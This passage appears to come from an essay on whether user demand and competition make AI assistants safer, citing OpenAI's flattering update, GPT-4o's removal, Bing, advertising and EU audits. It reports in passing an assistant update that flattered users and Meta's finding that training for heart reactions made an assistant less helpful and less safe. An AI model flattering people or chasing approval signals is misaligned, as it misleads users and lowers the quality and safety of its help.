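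Users don't always want the safer product. The people who tried OpenAI's flattering update before its release seemed to like it, and many people complained when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o. Meta's researchers found that training an assistant to earn more heart reactions made it somewhat less helpful and less safe. A company that relies only on users' reactions could end up with a worse assistant.

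People do leave an assistant when they have a reason they can understand, as some ChatGPT users did in February 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department. But those users were reacting to news of a contract, not to a fault in the assistant.

People may not leave a product even when they notice that it has got worse. In the Bing experiment, secretly reversing the order of the search results had little effect on which search engine people chose afterwards. When people do leave an assistant, the company may lose little money, because most users pay nothing. This may change as OpenAI brings advertising to ChatGPT in Europe, which it announced a few weeks before the EU designation. Free users would then bring in money, but OpenAI would also have a new reason to steer what they buy.

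Competition gives people alternatives, but to judge which assistant is safer, they need comparable test results from someone other than the assistants' developers. The EU's audits could provide some of this information from 2027. But so far they are set to cover ChatGPT and not its smaller rivals, so someone who reads a worrying audit of ChatGPT may find no similar audit of the assistant they are considering switching to.
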